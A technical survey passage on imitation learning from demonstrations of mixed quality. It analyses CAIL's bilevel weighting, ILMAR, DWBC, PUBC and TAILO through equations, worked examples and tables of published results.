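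This is a form of bilevel optimisation. The inner problem is to train the model for given weights, and the outer problem is to choose the weights based on the resulting model.

### The inner and the outer loss

The inner problem is AIRL on weighted data. With θ for the parameters of AIRL's discriminator D, which contains the learned reward f, the discriminator's loss is

L_in(θ, w) = mean over demonstrated pairs of w(s,a) · (−log D(s,a)) + E_learner[−log(1 − D(s,a))]

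The weights have a mean of 1 and apply only to the demonstrations. The policy trains by reinforcement learning on the reward log D − log(1 − D), as in ordinary AIRL.

The outer loss uses the ranking. CAIL adds up the learned reward along each ranked demonstration ξ, with later steps discounted, to get a learned return G(ξ). It then compares every two ranked demonstrations:

L_out(θ) = sum over pairs with ξᵢ ranked above ξⱼ of max(0, G(ξⱼ) − G(ξᵢ))

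A pair of demonstrations adds to the outer loss only when the learned reward ranks them in the wrong order, and the amount added is the size of the error. The outer loss therefore tests only the learned reward, not the policy's behavior.

### One iteration, with numbers

In principle, each change of the weights would require training the model to the end to see the effect. CAIL looks only one gradient step ahead. Each iteration has three steps, where μ is the step size for the model and η the step size for the weights:

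1. Trial update: θ′ = θ − μ · ∇L_in(θ, w)
2. Weight update: w_new = w − η · (gradient of L_out(θ′) with respect to w)
3. Real update: θ_new = θ − μ · ∇L_in(θ, w_new)

The trial update exists only to connect the weights to the outer loss, and CAIL discards θ′ afterwards. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on demonstrated pair i, and n the number of pairs. Leaving aside the rescaling of the weights, the chain rule gives

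∂L_out/∂wᵢ = −(μ/n) · ∇L_out(θ′) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

The last two terms form a dot product, which is positive if learning from pair i also improves the ranking. In that case the pair's weight rises, and if learning from the pair makes the ranking worse, the weight falls.

In the one-state example, the right action, A, occurs in 440 of the 1,000 samples and the wrong action, B, in 560. Suppose the discriminator has a single parameter, θ, with f = θ for A and f = −θ for B. Initially, θ = 0 and the current policy picks each action half of the time, so D is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 2/3, for both. All samples of an action share one weight, which starts at 1. Let μ be 1 and η be 0.1. In the only available ranking, a trajectory with eight A's and two B's is better than one with three A's and seven B's. Without discounting, their learned returns are 6θ and −4θ.

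In the trial update, samples of A raise θ and samples of B lower it, each in proportion to 1 − D = 1/3. The learner's term cancels. This gives θ′ = (0.44 − 0.56)/3 = −0.04, so the learned reward favours B only because B is more frequent. The learned returns are −0.24 for the better trajectory and 0.16 for the worse one, which gives an outer loss of 0.40.

Raising A's weight by one unit would raise θ′ by 0.44/3, or 0.147, and each unit of θ′ lowers the outer loss by 10. The gradient is therefore −1.47 for A's weight and, by the same calculation, +1.87 for B's. The new weights are 1.147 and 0.813. The real update starts again from θ = 0 and gives θ = (0.44 × 1.147 − 0.56 × 0.813)/3 = 0.016. The reward is now higher for A, which puts the trajectories in the right order.

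The example also shows a weakness of using a ranking loss with no margin. The outer loss is now zero because the order is right, so the weights stop moving as long as the order stays right. At this point A holds 53% of the total weight, compared with 44% at the start and 100% under the true confidences.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems. The first gives conditions under which the outer loss never rises from one iteration to the next. The outer loss has to be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at most M times as fast as θ, and the inner and outer gradients have to align:

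∇L_out(θ_new) · ∇L_in(θ, w_new) ≥ C · ‖∇L_in(θ, w_new)‖²

The step size μ must also be at most 2C/M. The theorem allows C to be zero, but μ would then have to be zero too, so only a positive C is useful.

Alignment is a strong requirement, because imitating the data better and ranking demonstrations better are different goals whose gradients need not agree. The proof deals with this by updating the model only when the inequality holds. The outer loss then cannot rise, but the model may stop changing. In the example, the rule would reject even the successful step, because the ranking loss is flat where that step ends, and its gradient of zero is not at least C times a positive number. A model that ranks everything correctly would stop training for the same reason, however poor its policy. The paper's practical update rule does not check the inequality, so the theorem does not cover it.

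The paper rounds off the ranking loss's corner at zero over a range of 0.00001 on either side. Within that range, the slope changes at a rate of 50,000 per unit of difference in learned return, so M is likely to be very large and the permitted μ very small.

The second theorem gives a rate of convergence. For a run of T iterations, with μ proportional to 1/T and η proportional to 1/√T, the smallest squared gradient of the outer loss with respect to the weights shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. A small gradient doesn't imply good weights here, because the chain-rule formula for the gradient contains μ as a factor. With μ at 0.001 instead of 1, the gradients in the example would be a thousand times smaller at the same weights. The paper's proof bounds the gradient by μ times a constant, so the choice of μ alone makes it vanish, whether the weights are good or bad. Adding up the bounds over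 all T iterations shows that the weights move by at most a constant divided by √T in total, so under the theorem's step sizes a longer run leaves them closer to where they started.

Even if the gradient vanished for a better reason, that would be little evidence that the weights are good for the policy. According to the paper, the weights approach the minimum of the outer loss only if that loss is convex in the weights, and there is no reason to expect this when the loss depends on them through a neural network. Even with convexity, the weights that minimize the ranking loss may not be the best ones for the policy. In the example, the outer loss after the trial step is convex in the two weights, and its minima include the weighting in which B still has 47% of the weight.

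### Does every weighting describe a policy?

The paper defines the weighted distribution as w(s,a) · p(s,a) and treats it as the behaviour of a new policy. The best weights are then those whose policy earns the highest return. Most weightings, however, do not match the occupancy measure of any policy, because visits have to balance. The visits to a state must equal the visits that start there plus the discounted visits that arrive from other states:

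sum over a of ρ(s,a) = P(start in s) + γ · sum over s′,a′ of P(s|s′,a′) · ρ(s′,a′)

In a corridor with a fork whose right-hand branch leads to a room, the weights could keep every right turn but remove every step inside the room. The weighted demonstrations would then describe an agent that always turns right but never reaches the room. CAIL places no constraint on the weights that would rule this out.

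The true weights r/α pass the test because they recover the distribution of the good policy. Giving each demonstration a single weight also works if all demonstrations start in the same state and actions have deterministic outcomes. When chance affects the results, these weights can favour demonstrators who were merely lucky.

The consequences depend on the inner method. Behavioural cloning compares only the weights of actions within the same state, so it always produces a policy, although that policy may visit different states from those in the weighted data. AIRL trains the learner to match the whole weighted distribution. If no policy can produce that distribution, the learner can only approximate it, and the discriminator can always distinguish the learner from the data. The experiments do not measure how far the learned weights were from balance.

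### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested CAIL on four tasks. In Reacher, a simulated two-link arm moves its tip to a target. In Ant, a four-legged body runs as fast as it can in one direction. In the other two tasks, a simulated Franka Panda arm and a real UR5e arm must each pick up a bottle, avoid an obstacle and put the bottle on a platform.

For Reacher and Ant, five policies each supplied 20% of the demonstrations: one fully trained by reinforcement learning and four saved earlier in training. For the arms, the researchers made demonstrations by hand that ranged from nearly optimal to colliding with the obstacle. Only 5% of the trajectories were ranked (10 of 200 in Reacher). The rankings followed the true return, so they involved no human judgment, and neither did the confidences in Wu and colleagues' tests.

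The table gives the average return after training. T-REX learns a reward directly from the ranked demonstrations and then trains a policy on it.

| Task | CAIL | 2IWIL | AIRL, no weights | T-REX | Optimal policy | Published p-value and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −7.8 | −23.1 | −25.9 | −66.4 | −4.3 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ (T-REX) |
| Ant | 3,826 | 3,474 | 3,016 | −1,868 | 4,787 | 0.14 (2IWIL) |
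| Simulated arm | −63 | −121 | −237 | −1,934 | −35 | 0.097 (2IWIL) |
| Real arm | −34 | −52 | −598 | −2,004 | −31 | 0.021 (AIRL) |

CAIL had the highest average on every task, but its lead over 2IWIL on Ant and on the simulated arm was not statistically significant at the 5% level. On Ant, CAIL's standard deviation of 940 was much larger than its lead of 352.

The paper describes each p-value as a comparison with the closest baseline, but this is wrong for two tasks. It compares CAIL with T-REX on Reacher and with AIRL on the real arm, although 2IWIL came closer on both. The mistake understates the evidence for CAIL. Assuming ten runs per method, the paper's means and standard deviations reproduce the published p-values, and the same calculation against 2IWIL gives a p-value below 0.0001 on both tasks. The comparison with AIRL on the real arm looks weaker only because AIRL's results varied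 so much.

Returns on the arm tasks include penalties for detours, so they exaggerate the practical differences between methods. CAIL delivered the bottle in all 100 trials on both arms. 2IWIL also had a high success rate but took longer routes. Unweighted AIRL succeeded in 87% of trials in simulation and 33% on the real arm.

In another test, the researchers removed the optimal policy's demonstrations from the Ant data. CAIL again did best, this time significantly (p = 0.0067 against 2IWIL). AIRL's return rose early in training, then fell back towards the average return of the demonstrations. Weighting can help even without an optimal demonstrator because mediocre policies also differ in quality, and a ranking identifies the better ones.

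Like AIRL, CAIL needs trial runs, and the average run on the real arm took about 39 hours. CAIL also adds a second step size to tune, though on Ant any η between 0.001 and 100 worked. The range for μ was narrower, from 0.00003 to 0.0003.

### Why evenly spaced confidences hurt 2IWIL

The experiments provided only rankings, so to run 2IWIL the researchers gave the best-ranked trajectory a confidence of 1 and the worst 0, and spaced the others evenly between them. They attribute 2IWIL's weaker results to this even spacing, because trajectories next to each other in the ranking need not be equally far apart in quality.

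Evenly spaced scores can give the optimal policy too little weight. Suppose the ten ranked trajectories in Reacher include two from each of the five policies. The scores run 1, 0.89, 0.78 and so on down to 0, and add up to 5. The two optimal trajectories have 1.89 of this, or 38%. If the policies are easy to tell apart, the optimal trajectories should have nearly all the weight, because their true confidence is close to 1 and that of the others is close to 0. Even spacing also puts the share of good data at 0.5, when it is really 0.2.

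Ranking more trajectories does not fix this. Even with all 200 ranked, the optimal policy's share would be 36%. Consistent with this, 2IWIL's return on Reacher rose from −33.5 with two ranked trajectories to −23.3 with ten, but was −25.2 with all 200. The error comes from the conversion, as it did when Shinoda and colleagues turned drowsiness ratings into probabilities. We can therefore learn a lot from the comparison about how to use rankings, but very little about how 2IWIL performs with the confidences it was designed for.

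### Ten thousand weights and forty-five comparisons

Reacher has 200 trajectories of 50 steps each, so CAIL learns 10,000 weights. Ten ranked trajectories provide only 45 pairwise comparisons, and many different weightings satisfy all of them. Some would fit the rankings only by coincidence. For example, if the better trajectories all happened to start on the left, a reward for being on the left would rank them correctly, and the weights would shift towards leftward movements. The ranked trajectories are also part of the training data, so the outer loss is not an independent check.

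CAIL shows no such overfitting in Reacher, where its return was −8.0 with two ranked trajectories and −7.8 with all 200. This result is hard to explain because two trajectories give only one comparison. It may partly be because state-action pairs from the same policy have similar gradients, so one comparison moves thousands of weights in the same direction. A run with a random or reversed ranking would show how much the ranking itself contributes, but the paper doesn't include one.

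T-REX needed far more rankings. Its return was −83.7 with two ranked trajectories and −91.8 with 40, and it approached 2IWIL's return only when all 200 were ranked. Rankings thus seem more useful for choosing the weights of another loss than as a training loss themselves. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, found the same with much larger models. They trained reward models, which score the answers of language models, on people's choices between two answers. The goal was to rank the language models correctly. With equal weights, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.54. Training directly on the ranking gave 0.33, whereas keeping the usual training loss and using the ranking to choose the weights gave 0.63.

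Another way to learn from few rankings is to create more comparisons. LEOPARD, the method in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), does this by ranking every positive demonstration above the learner's own behaviour. Like T-REX, it fits its reward directly to rankings.

Driss and colleagues also offer two remedies for overfitting. One is to compute each example's weight from its content, using a simple function with 4,609 parameters, instead of learning a separate weight for each of about 45,000 examples. The resulting models did about as well as those trained with separate weights, and the function can also weight examples that arrive later. The other remedy is to keep the outer set apart from the training data, which takes few good examples away from training. For every amount of high-quality data they tried, reserving 250 examples for choosing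 the weights and training on the rest worked best.

### Offline learning: the meta-learned action ranker

*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2024) applies CAIL's idea to offline learning, which uses only recorded data. Its method, ILMAR, needs no human rankings. It uses a small set of expert demonstrations (one trajectory in the main tests) and a large supplementary set of unknown quality.

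ILMAR trains a network, the action ranker, that takes a state and two actions and estimates the probability that the first action is better. To weight a demonstrated state-action pair, it compares the demonstrated action with the one the current policy would choose. The weight is the probability that the demonstrated action is better if that probability is above one half, and zero otherwise, so the rule combines hard filtering with soft weighting. The standard rises as the policy improves during training, so a mediocre demonstration can be useful early on and get zero weight once the policy chooses better actions.

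The ranker learns from two signals. The first is a set of comparisons that ILMAR assumes: the expert's action is better than the policy's, and any action from a demonstration or the policy is better than a random one. The set doesn't include direct comparisons between experts and poor demonstrators, because the data rarely show both in the same state.

The second signal is the bilevel one. The policy takes one step of weighted behavioural cloning, from θ to θ′, and the outer loss measures how well the result imitates the expert:

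L_meta = mean over expert pairs of −log π_θ′(a|s)

The gradient runs back through the policy step into the ranker's parameters. As in CAIL, a pair gains weight if learning from it lowers the outer loss. Unlike CAIL, ILMAR keeps the policy step, so each iteration has two updates instead of three.

The tests used four simulated bodies that learn to move. In the hardest setting, the supplementary set mixed 400 expert trajectories with 1,600 from four weaker policies. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100, the averages were:

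| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning on all data | 71.0 |
| ISW-BC, the best competing method | 77.3 |
| ILMAR, assumed comparisons only | 87.8 |
| ILMAR, outer loss only | 58.6 |
| ILMAR, both | 93.2 |

The ranker's assumed comparisons account for most of the improvement over ISW-BC, which weights pairs with a classifier that separates expert from other data. Adding the outer loss to these comparisons improves the result by 5.4 points, but the outer loss alone does worse than no weighting. Its results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,959 around a mean return of 2,443 on the humanoid.

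Without the assumed comparisons, the outer loss settled at a higher value in training. This suggests that the ranker failed to minimise the outer loss, not that it overfitted to the single expert trajectory. Fan and colleagues explain the failure using the alignment condition from CAIL's first theorem. Without other guidance, they argue, the outer and inner gradients can point in different directions.

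The comparison behind the 93.2 also somewhat favours ILMAR, because the researchers tuned the strengths of its two signals separately for each task but ran most competitors with published settings. With both strengths fixed at 1 and five expert trajectories, ILMAR scored 90.9 and ISW-BC 84.9. Adding the outer loss to ISW-BC raised its score to 90.0 on the same data, which means much of the benefit carries over to other methods. When only 100 of the 500 supplementary trajectories were poor, plain behavioural cloning already scored 98.4 and ILMAR 99.0.

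### Looking further than one step

The dot product in CAIL's weight update is closely related to the influence function, an older tool from statistics that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. The full formula includes the curvature of the training loss. The simplest approximation leaves this out and keeps only the dot product between the gradient of the example's loss and the gradient of the loss of interest. Work on influence functions therefore also tests the signal CAIL relies on.

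Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, scored robot demonstrations in this way, with a few good demonstrations as the outer set. They found that the scores of single steps were noisy, and that selecting the best-scoring steps gave a dataset with many moments of grasping and few of reaching. They therefore gave each step the score of its best match among the steps in the outer set, since a step that teaches grasping may not help with anything else. They then averaged the scores over each demonstration and kept or dropped it whole. In simulation, with 10 successful demonstrations as the outer set and a pool of 100 successes and 100 failures, the method outperformed earlier selection methods by up to 23.2%. On real robots, it outperformed them by up to 30.0%. The method kept as many demonstrations as there were successes in the pool, a number that a user would not normally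 know. CAIL gives every step its own weight, so the same noise may affect it.

An outer loss can also measure success at the task itself. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) defines a demonstration's influence as the effect of its weight on the policy's expected return, estimated from scored trial runs. *ATHENA* (2026) applies this to a large general-purpose robot model.

CAIL looks only one step ahead, which may be a serious limitation. Driss and colleagues computed the gradient through long stretches of training, typically 5–10% of a run, and found that very short stretches did significant harm. They suggest this may explain some earlier failures of learned weights. Their evidence comes from reward models, and nobody has run the same comparison for CAIL.

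One-step updates do work in some cases of behavioural cloning. Parekh and colleagues use them to estimate the lowest loss a policy can reach on each group of demonstrations, then give more weight to the groups whose loss is furthest above that minimum. On a block-lifting task with 60 optimal and 30 suboptimal demonstrations, their method gave the optimal group 94% of the weight. Remix, an earlier method that takes its targets from a policy trained on the unweighted data, gave the suboptimal group 53%. The choice of method made a significant difference to success on this task but not on a second one, opening a drawer or moving a slider.

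This method needs the demonstrations to be grouped, but it doesn't need a label for which group is good. It identifies the bad group by its lowest possible loss, which is high because erratic behaviour is hard to imitate. A demonstrator who made the same mistake every time would be easy to imitate and could keep a large weight.

The best weights may also change as the policy learns. A method that computes its weights once, before training, would miss such changes, whereas CAIL and ILMAR update theirs throughout. *RefreshGrad* (2026) has no outer loss, but it regularly rescores short segments of demonstrations using five signals from the current policy and samples the more useful ones more often. On ten simulated tasks with visual disturbances, its success rate was 76.1%, compared with 60.7% for uniform sampling.

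## A small expert set and a large unlabelled pool: discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning

ILMAR replaces CAIL's ranking and trial runs with a few expert demonstrations (the expert set) and a large store of recordings of unknown quality (the pool). A simpler method is to train a discriminator on the same data. The discriminator can score each state-action pair in the pool by how closely it resembles the expert's behaviour, and behavioural cloning can use the scores as weights.

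Xu and colleagues built discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC) on this idea. Besides the two datasets, the user has to supply the share of the pool that is good.

### Why a plain classifier rejects good data

The obvious discriminator learns to output 1 on the expert set and 0 on the pool:

L_plain(d) = E_expert[−log d(s,a)] + E_pool[−log(1 − d(s,a))]

The second term wrongly pushes the output towards 0 for every good pair in the pool. With unlimited data this would do little harm. The best output for a pair is p_good/(p_good + p), where p is its frequency in the pool. If only good demonstrators produce the pair, p equals α · p_good and the output is 1/(1 + α), or 0.77 when α is 0.3. Pairs that only bad demonstrators produce get 0, so the good pairs in the pool still score higher.

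Real expert sets are small, however, and continuous states rarely repeat, so a flexible network can memorise which set each pair came from. It then outputs 1 on the expert set and 0 on the whole pool, which brings the loss to zero and gives good and bad pairs in the pool the same score.

### The positive-unlabelled loss

Positive-unlabelled learning starts from the loss we would use if somebody had already sorted the pool. With η for the assumed share of good pairs, it is

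η · E_good[−log d] + (1 − η) · E_bad[−log(1 − d)]

We have no set of purely bad pairs. But the pool is a mixture, so the average of any quantity over the pool is η times its average over good pairs plus 1 − η times its average over bad ones. Applying this to −log(1 − d) and rearranging gives

(1 − η) · E_bad[−log(1 − d)] = E_pool[−log(1 − d)] − η · E_good[−log(1 − d)]

The expert set can stand in for the good pairs, so the loss becomes

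L_d = η · E_expert[−log d] + E_pool[−log(1 − d)] − η · E_expert[−log(1 − d)]

The last term cancels the penalty that the middle term wrongly puts on good pairs in the pool. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) gives the same derivation for ORIL, a method that uses the discriminator's output as a reward for offline reinforcement learning. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) used the approach a year earlier.

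With unlimited data, the new loss is smallest at d = η · p_good/p. If η equals the true share α, this is the confidence r(s,a) from Bayes' rule. The plain loss would rank the pairs in the same order, since its output also rises with p_good/p. The correction therefore changes the scale of the scores and stops the loss from pushing them down in regions that only good demonstrators visit.

It does not prevent memorisation. As with 2IWIL, the measured loss can fall without limit, here because the two expert terms add up to −η · log(d/(1 − d)). 2IWIL's remedy of keeping the estimate of the bad part from falling below zero would also work, but DWBC instead restricts d to between 0.1 and 0.9.

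### The assumed share is a hidden label

We cannot determine the share of good pairs from the data. In the one-state example, 440 of the 1,000 samples are A, the good demonstrator's only choice, and the true share is 0.3. A share of 0.44 would fit equally well if the poor demonstrator never picked A, as would a share of 0.1 if the poor demonstrator picked A 38% of the time. All three cases produce the same expert set and the same pool. The counts rule out only shares above 0.44.

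So η is also a label that has to come from outside, though it is one judgement about the whole pool instead of one per pair. Researchers tend to fix it by convention. ORIL and DWBC use 0.5 throughout, and *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2023) describes 0.5 as the usual choice.

If η differs from the true share α, the output is η/α times the true confidence, up to the maximum. In the example, A gets 0.68 when η = α, 0.23 when η = 0.1 and the maximum when η = 0.5. B gets 0 in all three cases, so the error is harmless in this example. The error matters when bad demonstrators also do what the expert does, or something the network cannot distinguish from it.

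### The policy as an input

DWBC's discriminator takes as input the state, the action and log π(a|s), the log-probability that the current policy assigns to the demonstrated action. Xu and colleagues motivate the third input with a case where the expert set contains only the last parts of expert trajectories, and the pool contains the first parts of other expert trajectories mixed with bad data. Every state in the pool then looks unlike those in the expert set. A policy that has learned something from the expert set may still give the good actions in the pool a higher probability than the bad ones, which helps the discriminator separate them.

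The policy is updated at every training step and the discriminator at every hundredth, each with its own loss. The two are meant to improve each other, whereas in GAIL they compete. But the loop could also reinforce mistakes, because the discriminator takes the policy's action probabilities as input, and a policy that has picked up bad behaviour from the pool gives that behaviour a high probability too. The paper reports no results without this input, so we cannot tell how much it contributes.

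The log-probability input can also be used to compare finished policies without running them. Xu and colleagues gave the discriminator expert pairs together with each policy's log-probabilities and averaged its output. For nine policies on each of three tasks, the averages ranked almost any two policies in the order of their true returns.

### From a worst case to a weight

Since the policy is now an input, changing the policy changes the discriminator's loss. Xu and colleagues let the policy make this loss as large as possible, reasoning that a discriminator trained against the worst case is more robust. By the chain rule, the policy's effect on the loss through one pair is a product of three factors:

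(change of the loss with d) · (change of d with log π) · (change of log π with the policy's parameters)

The first factor is 1/(1 − d) for a pool pair and −η/(d(1 − d)) for an expert pair. The second factor depends on the discriminator network's internals, and the derivation drops it. The remaining expression has the form of a weighted BC loss, with the first factor as the weight.

Dropping the second factor is harmless if it has the same positive value for every pair, but nothing guarantees this. The argument therefore motivates the weights without proving that they are the right ones. On its own, the derived term would even be a bad objective, because it makes the policy imitate every pair in the pool and avoid the expert's actions. DWBC fixes this by adding ordinary BC on the expert set, multiplied by a constant K:

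minimise over π: E_expert[(K − η/(d(1 − d))) · (−log π)] + E_pool[(1/(1 − d)) · (−log π)]

The pool weight increases with d, as it should, but it is not the density ratio that would reweight the pool's distribution to match the expert's.

### The weights in numbers

The paper's appendix gives the constants, which are the same for all datasets: η = 0.5, K = 7.5 and d between 0.1 and 0.9.

| Discriminator output d | Weight of an expert pair | Weight of a pool pair |
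|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 5.12 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 5.12 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.94 | 10.00 |

DWBC gives pairs in the pool weights between 1.11 and 10, so it never excludes bad data entirely. The best pair counts nine times as much as the worst.

The expert weights peak where the discriminator's output is near 0.5, and an expert pair that it confidently classifies as expert counts about a third as much as one at the peak. A pair gets the same low weight whether the discriminator is confidently right or confidently wrong about it, which protects the policy early in training. The paper's theory allows any K from 1 upwards, but below 5.56 the expert weights at both ends of the discriminator's output range turn negative, and training would push the policy away from the expert's actions.

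### Results on 36 datasets

Xu and colleagues tested DWBC on data from D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. They built three groups of 12 datasets:

- **Expert and random.** For each of four MuJoCo bodies, they hid 30%, 60% or 90% of ten expert trajectories among 1,000 random ones. The remaining expert trajectories became the expert set.
- **Graded mixtures.** The same four bodies, with trajectories of every level. They took every second, fifth or tenth of the best 5% as the expert set and left the rest in the pool.
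- **Expert and cloned.** Four tasks for a simulated hand, with 100 expert trajectories and 1,000 from a low-scoring source, split like the first group.

Each dataset's name includes its percentage or interval, so the pool in "exp-rand-90" contains 90% of the expert trajectories. The table averages the paper's scores within each group, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

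| Group | BC on the expert set | BC on all data | ORIL | DWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and random | 48 | 10 | 27 | 69 |
| Graded mixtures | 46 | 43 | 58 | 57 |
| Expert and cloned | 44 | 3 | 12 | 53 |

The paper counts DWBC as the best method on 27 of the 36 datasets, including 21 of the 24 that combine expert data with poor data. This implies that it was best on 6 of the 12 graded mixtures, but in the printed scores it is best on only 5 of them, which makes the total 26, including one tie. A baseline that takes its weights from an earlier copy of the policy usually scored below plain BC.

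DWBC helps most when nearly all the expert data is in the pool. On hopper exp-rand-90 it scored 86.7, compared with 24.2 for BC trained on the single trajectory in the expert set. DWBC had scored 87.2 with seven trajectories in the expert set, so its score barely changed when six of them moved to the pool.

DWBC also clearly lost to BC on some datasets. On door exp-cloned-30, where the hand opens a door, DWBC scored 5.2 and BC on the expert set scored 31.0, though the BC score varied widely between runs. On halfcheetah mixed-10, DWBC scored 27.8 and BC on all data scored 33.0. The halfcheetah result illustrates a general weakness with graded mixtures. As Fan and colleagues argue, a discriminator trained to identify expert data gives low scores to everything else, including decent behaviour the policy could still learn from.

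DWBC took 1 hour and 44 minutes to train, compared with 52 minutes for BC and 8 hours and 40 minutes for ORIL, which has to solve a reinforcement-learning problem.

### How it copes with a pool of random data

In halfcheetah exp-rand-90, good pairs make up 0.9% of the pool. Even if the discriminator gave every good pair 0.9 and every random pair 0.1, the random data would have 35% of the total weight. The expert set would have 62%, with only a thousandth of the data, because the objective averages over each set separately and the size of the pool therefore makes no difference. Without this separate averaging, the random data would have far more of the weight.

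The other reason is that BC compares weights only within similar states, so random data can do little harm in states that the expert never visits. How far the states overlap depends on the task:

| Task (exp-rand-90) | Average length of a random trajectory | Good pairs in the pool | BC on the expert set | DWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 22 steps | 29% | 24.2 | 86.7 |
| Walker2d | 20 steps | 31% | 45.8 | 90.1 |
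| Ant | about 180 steps | about 4.5% | 11.1 | 25.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 steps | 0.9% | 1.3 | 3.4 |

Expert trajectories on these tasks usually last 1,000 steps. A random policy on Hopper or Walker2d falls over almost at once, which ends the episode, so its data covers only the first moments. Trajectory counts therefore understate the share of good data on these two tasks. On Hopper, only nine of 1,009 trajectories are good, but they hold 29% of the pairs. HalfCheetah episodes do not end early, so random data there outnumbers good data by more than a hundred to one. These four results can't separate the effect of overlap from the effect of the share of good data, and HalfCheetah is also the hardest of the four tasks for BC.

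In Hopper, the result depends heavily on how much the expert's states overlap with the random policy's. If both passed through the same states during their first 22 steps, random actions would get roughly 88% of the weight in those states, even with a perfect discriminator, and the learned policy would probably fall. The learned policy's score of 86.7 suggests that the states separate much sooner.

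The assumed share makes overlap more damaging. With η at 0.5, the discriminator's best output reaches the upper limit for every pair whose true confidence is at least 1.8 · α. That threshold is a reasonable 53% on Hopper but only 1.6% on HalfCheetah, so a HalfCheetah pair that almost certainly came from the random policy can get the full weight of 10. The true share was below one third in all the expert-and-random pools, and as low as 0.3%. The paper reports no results with any other η.

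### When most of the pool is good

Fan and colleagues also ran DWBC in their tests of ILMAR, with the same single expert trajectory and 400 more expert trajectories in every pool. Only the number of weaker trajectories varied. Xu and colleagues' published code includes a similar setting, but their paper has no results for it.

| Expert trajectories in the pool | BC on all data | DWBC |
|---|---|---|
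| 80% | 98.4 | 65.6 |
| 50% | 89.3 | 67.5 |
| 20% | 71.0 | 75.7 |

DWBC did better as the pool got worse, and it beat plain BC only on the worst pool. Its poor results came from two of the four tasks. With the 80% pool, it matched the expert on Ant and Hopper, but its return on Humanoid was 1,337, against the expert's 7,025, and its return on Walker2d was less than half the expert's.

A likely cause of this is the separate averaging that protects DWBC from random data. With a true share of 0.8, an η of 0.5 would give good pool pairs an output of 0.625 and a weight of 2.67, compared with 1.11 for bad pairs. At these outputs, the single trajectory in the expert set would hold about 70% of the total weight, and the effective sample size would be about 2 trajectories out of 501. This is the concentrated kind of weight collapse. It can't be the only cause, because the same concentration did no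 harm on Ant and Hopper. The wrong η does not explain the result, because it brings the weight of good pairs too close to that of bad pairs, which makes the method more like plain BC, and plain BC did very well here.

Results from Sun and colleagues also suggest that the small expert set limits performance. They trained a generative model to produce more expert-like pairs and ran DWBC on the enlarged set. This improved on ordinary DWBC in all nine tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated bodies, and raised the return on a walking task from 167 to 377. On two tasks, ordinary DWBC did worse than a baseline without expert labels, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

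### Selecting whole trajectories in rounds

Wang, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning*, avoid the assumed share altogether. Their method, PUBC, makes its own negative examples by combining states and actions that do not belong together, such as an expert's state with a random action. It then works in rounds:

1. Train three classifiers to separate the trusted pairs from the artificial negatives.
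2. Average each classifier's outputs over every trajectory in the pool.
3. Draw a histogram of these averages, and place a threshold in the dip to the left of the highest peak.
4. Take the trajectories that most classifiers put above the threshold as the new trusted set, and repeat until it changes by less than 2%.

PUBC then runs ordinary BC on the selected trajectories, so it is a form of hard filtering. On recordings of a three-fingered robot lifting a cube, the first round found 200 of 1,198 expert trajectories. The fourth found 1,194, with only nine false positives.

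Across all datasets, PUBC classified 99.6% of trajectories correctly, compared with 89.7% for the positive-unlabelled loss and 88.3% for the version whose bad part can't fall below zero. The comparison is unfair to the last two because Wang and colleagues set η, the assumed share of good data, to 0.4%, the size of the trusted set relative to the pool, when about half of the trajectories in the robot pools were good. With an η that low, even a perfect discriminator outputs less than 0.01 on every pair. The two methods probably worked as well as they did because they also used the histogram threshold, which depends only on the order of the scores.

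The comparison of trained policies does not have this problem, since DWBC ran with its published settings. On the real robot, PUBC scored 0.65 on lifting, DWBC 0.54, and plain BC 0.31. On pushing a cube, PUBC and DWBC were nearly equal at 0.83 and 0.81. Over the 12 datasets, PUBC's total was 12% higher than DWBC's.

Instead of an assumed share, PUBC requires a trusted set that is not too small and a histogram with two separate peaks, which a graded mixture may not produce. When the trusted set was 0.4% of the pool, accuracy was at least 99% on all six datasets in this test, but at 0.1% training collapsed completely on three of them. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method failed on both real-robot datasets.

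PUBC also selects data for its similarity to one particular expert, not for its quality. When a pool held data from two about equally good policies, it classified the second policy's data as negative, separating the two with at least 99% accuracy. This may be an advantage, since Guo and colleagues' policies performed much worse when data from two skilled operators were pooled, but it discards good data.

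### Finding safe negatives first

TAILO, the method of Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, uses an expert set that contains states but no actions. It trains two discriminators in turn. The first uses the positive-unlabelled loss with an assumed share of 0.2 and ranks the pool's trajectories by their average score. The lowest 80% count as "safe" negatives. The second normally learns to separate the expert set from these alone, with the plain loss, which is much less of a mistake once most good trajectories are out of the way. (As printed, the formula for the first loss takes the maximum of zero and the estimate with its sign reversed, which would cancel the term; Wang and colleagues print it correctly.)

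With c for the output of the second discriminator, the weight of step i in a trajectory is

w(sᵢ,aᵢ) = sum over j ≥ 0 of γʲ · (c(sᵢ₊ⱼ)/(1 − c(sᵢ₊ⱼ)))^1.25

A step thus gets its weight from the states that follow it. With γ = 0.998, an expert-like state 500 steps later still counts for 37% of its value. This helps at the start of an episode, where good and bad trajectories look so alike that a discriminator given single steps can barely tell them apart. The weights also cover a much wider range than DWBC's. An output of 0.9 contributes 243 times as much as one of 0.1, so a trajectory that never resembles the expert contributes almost nothing.

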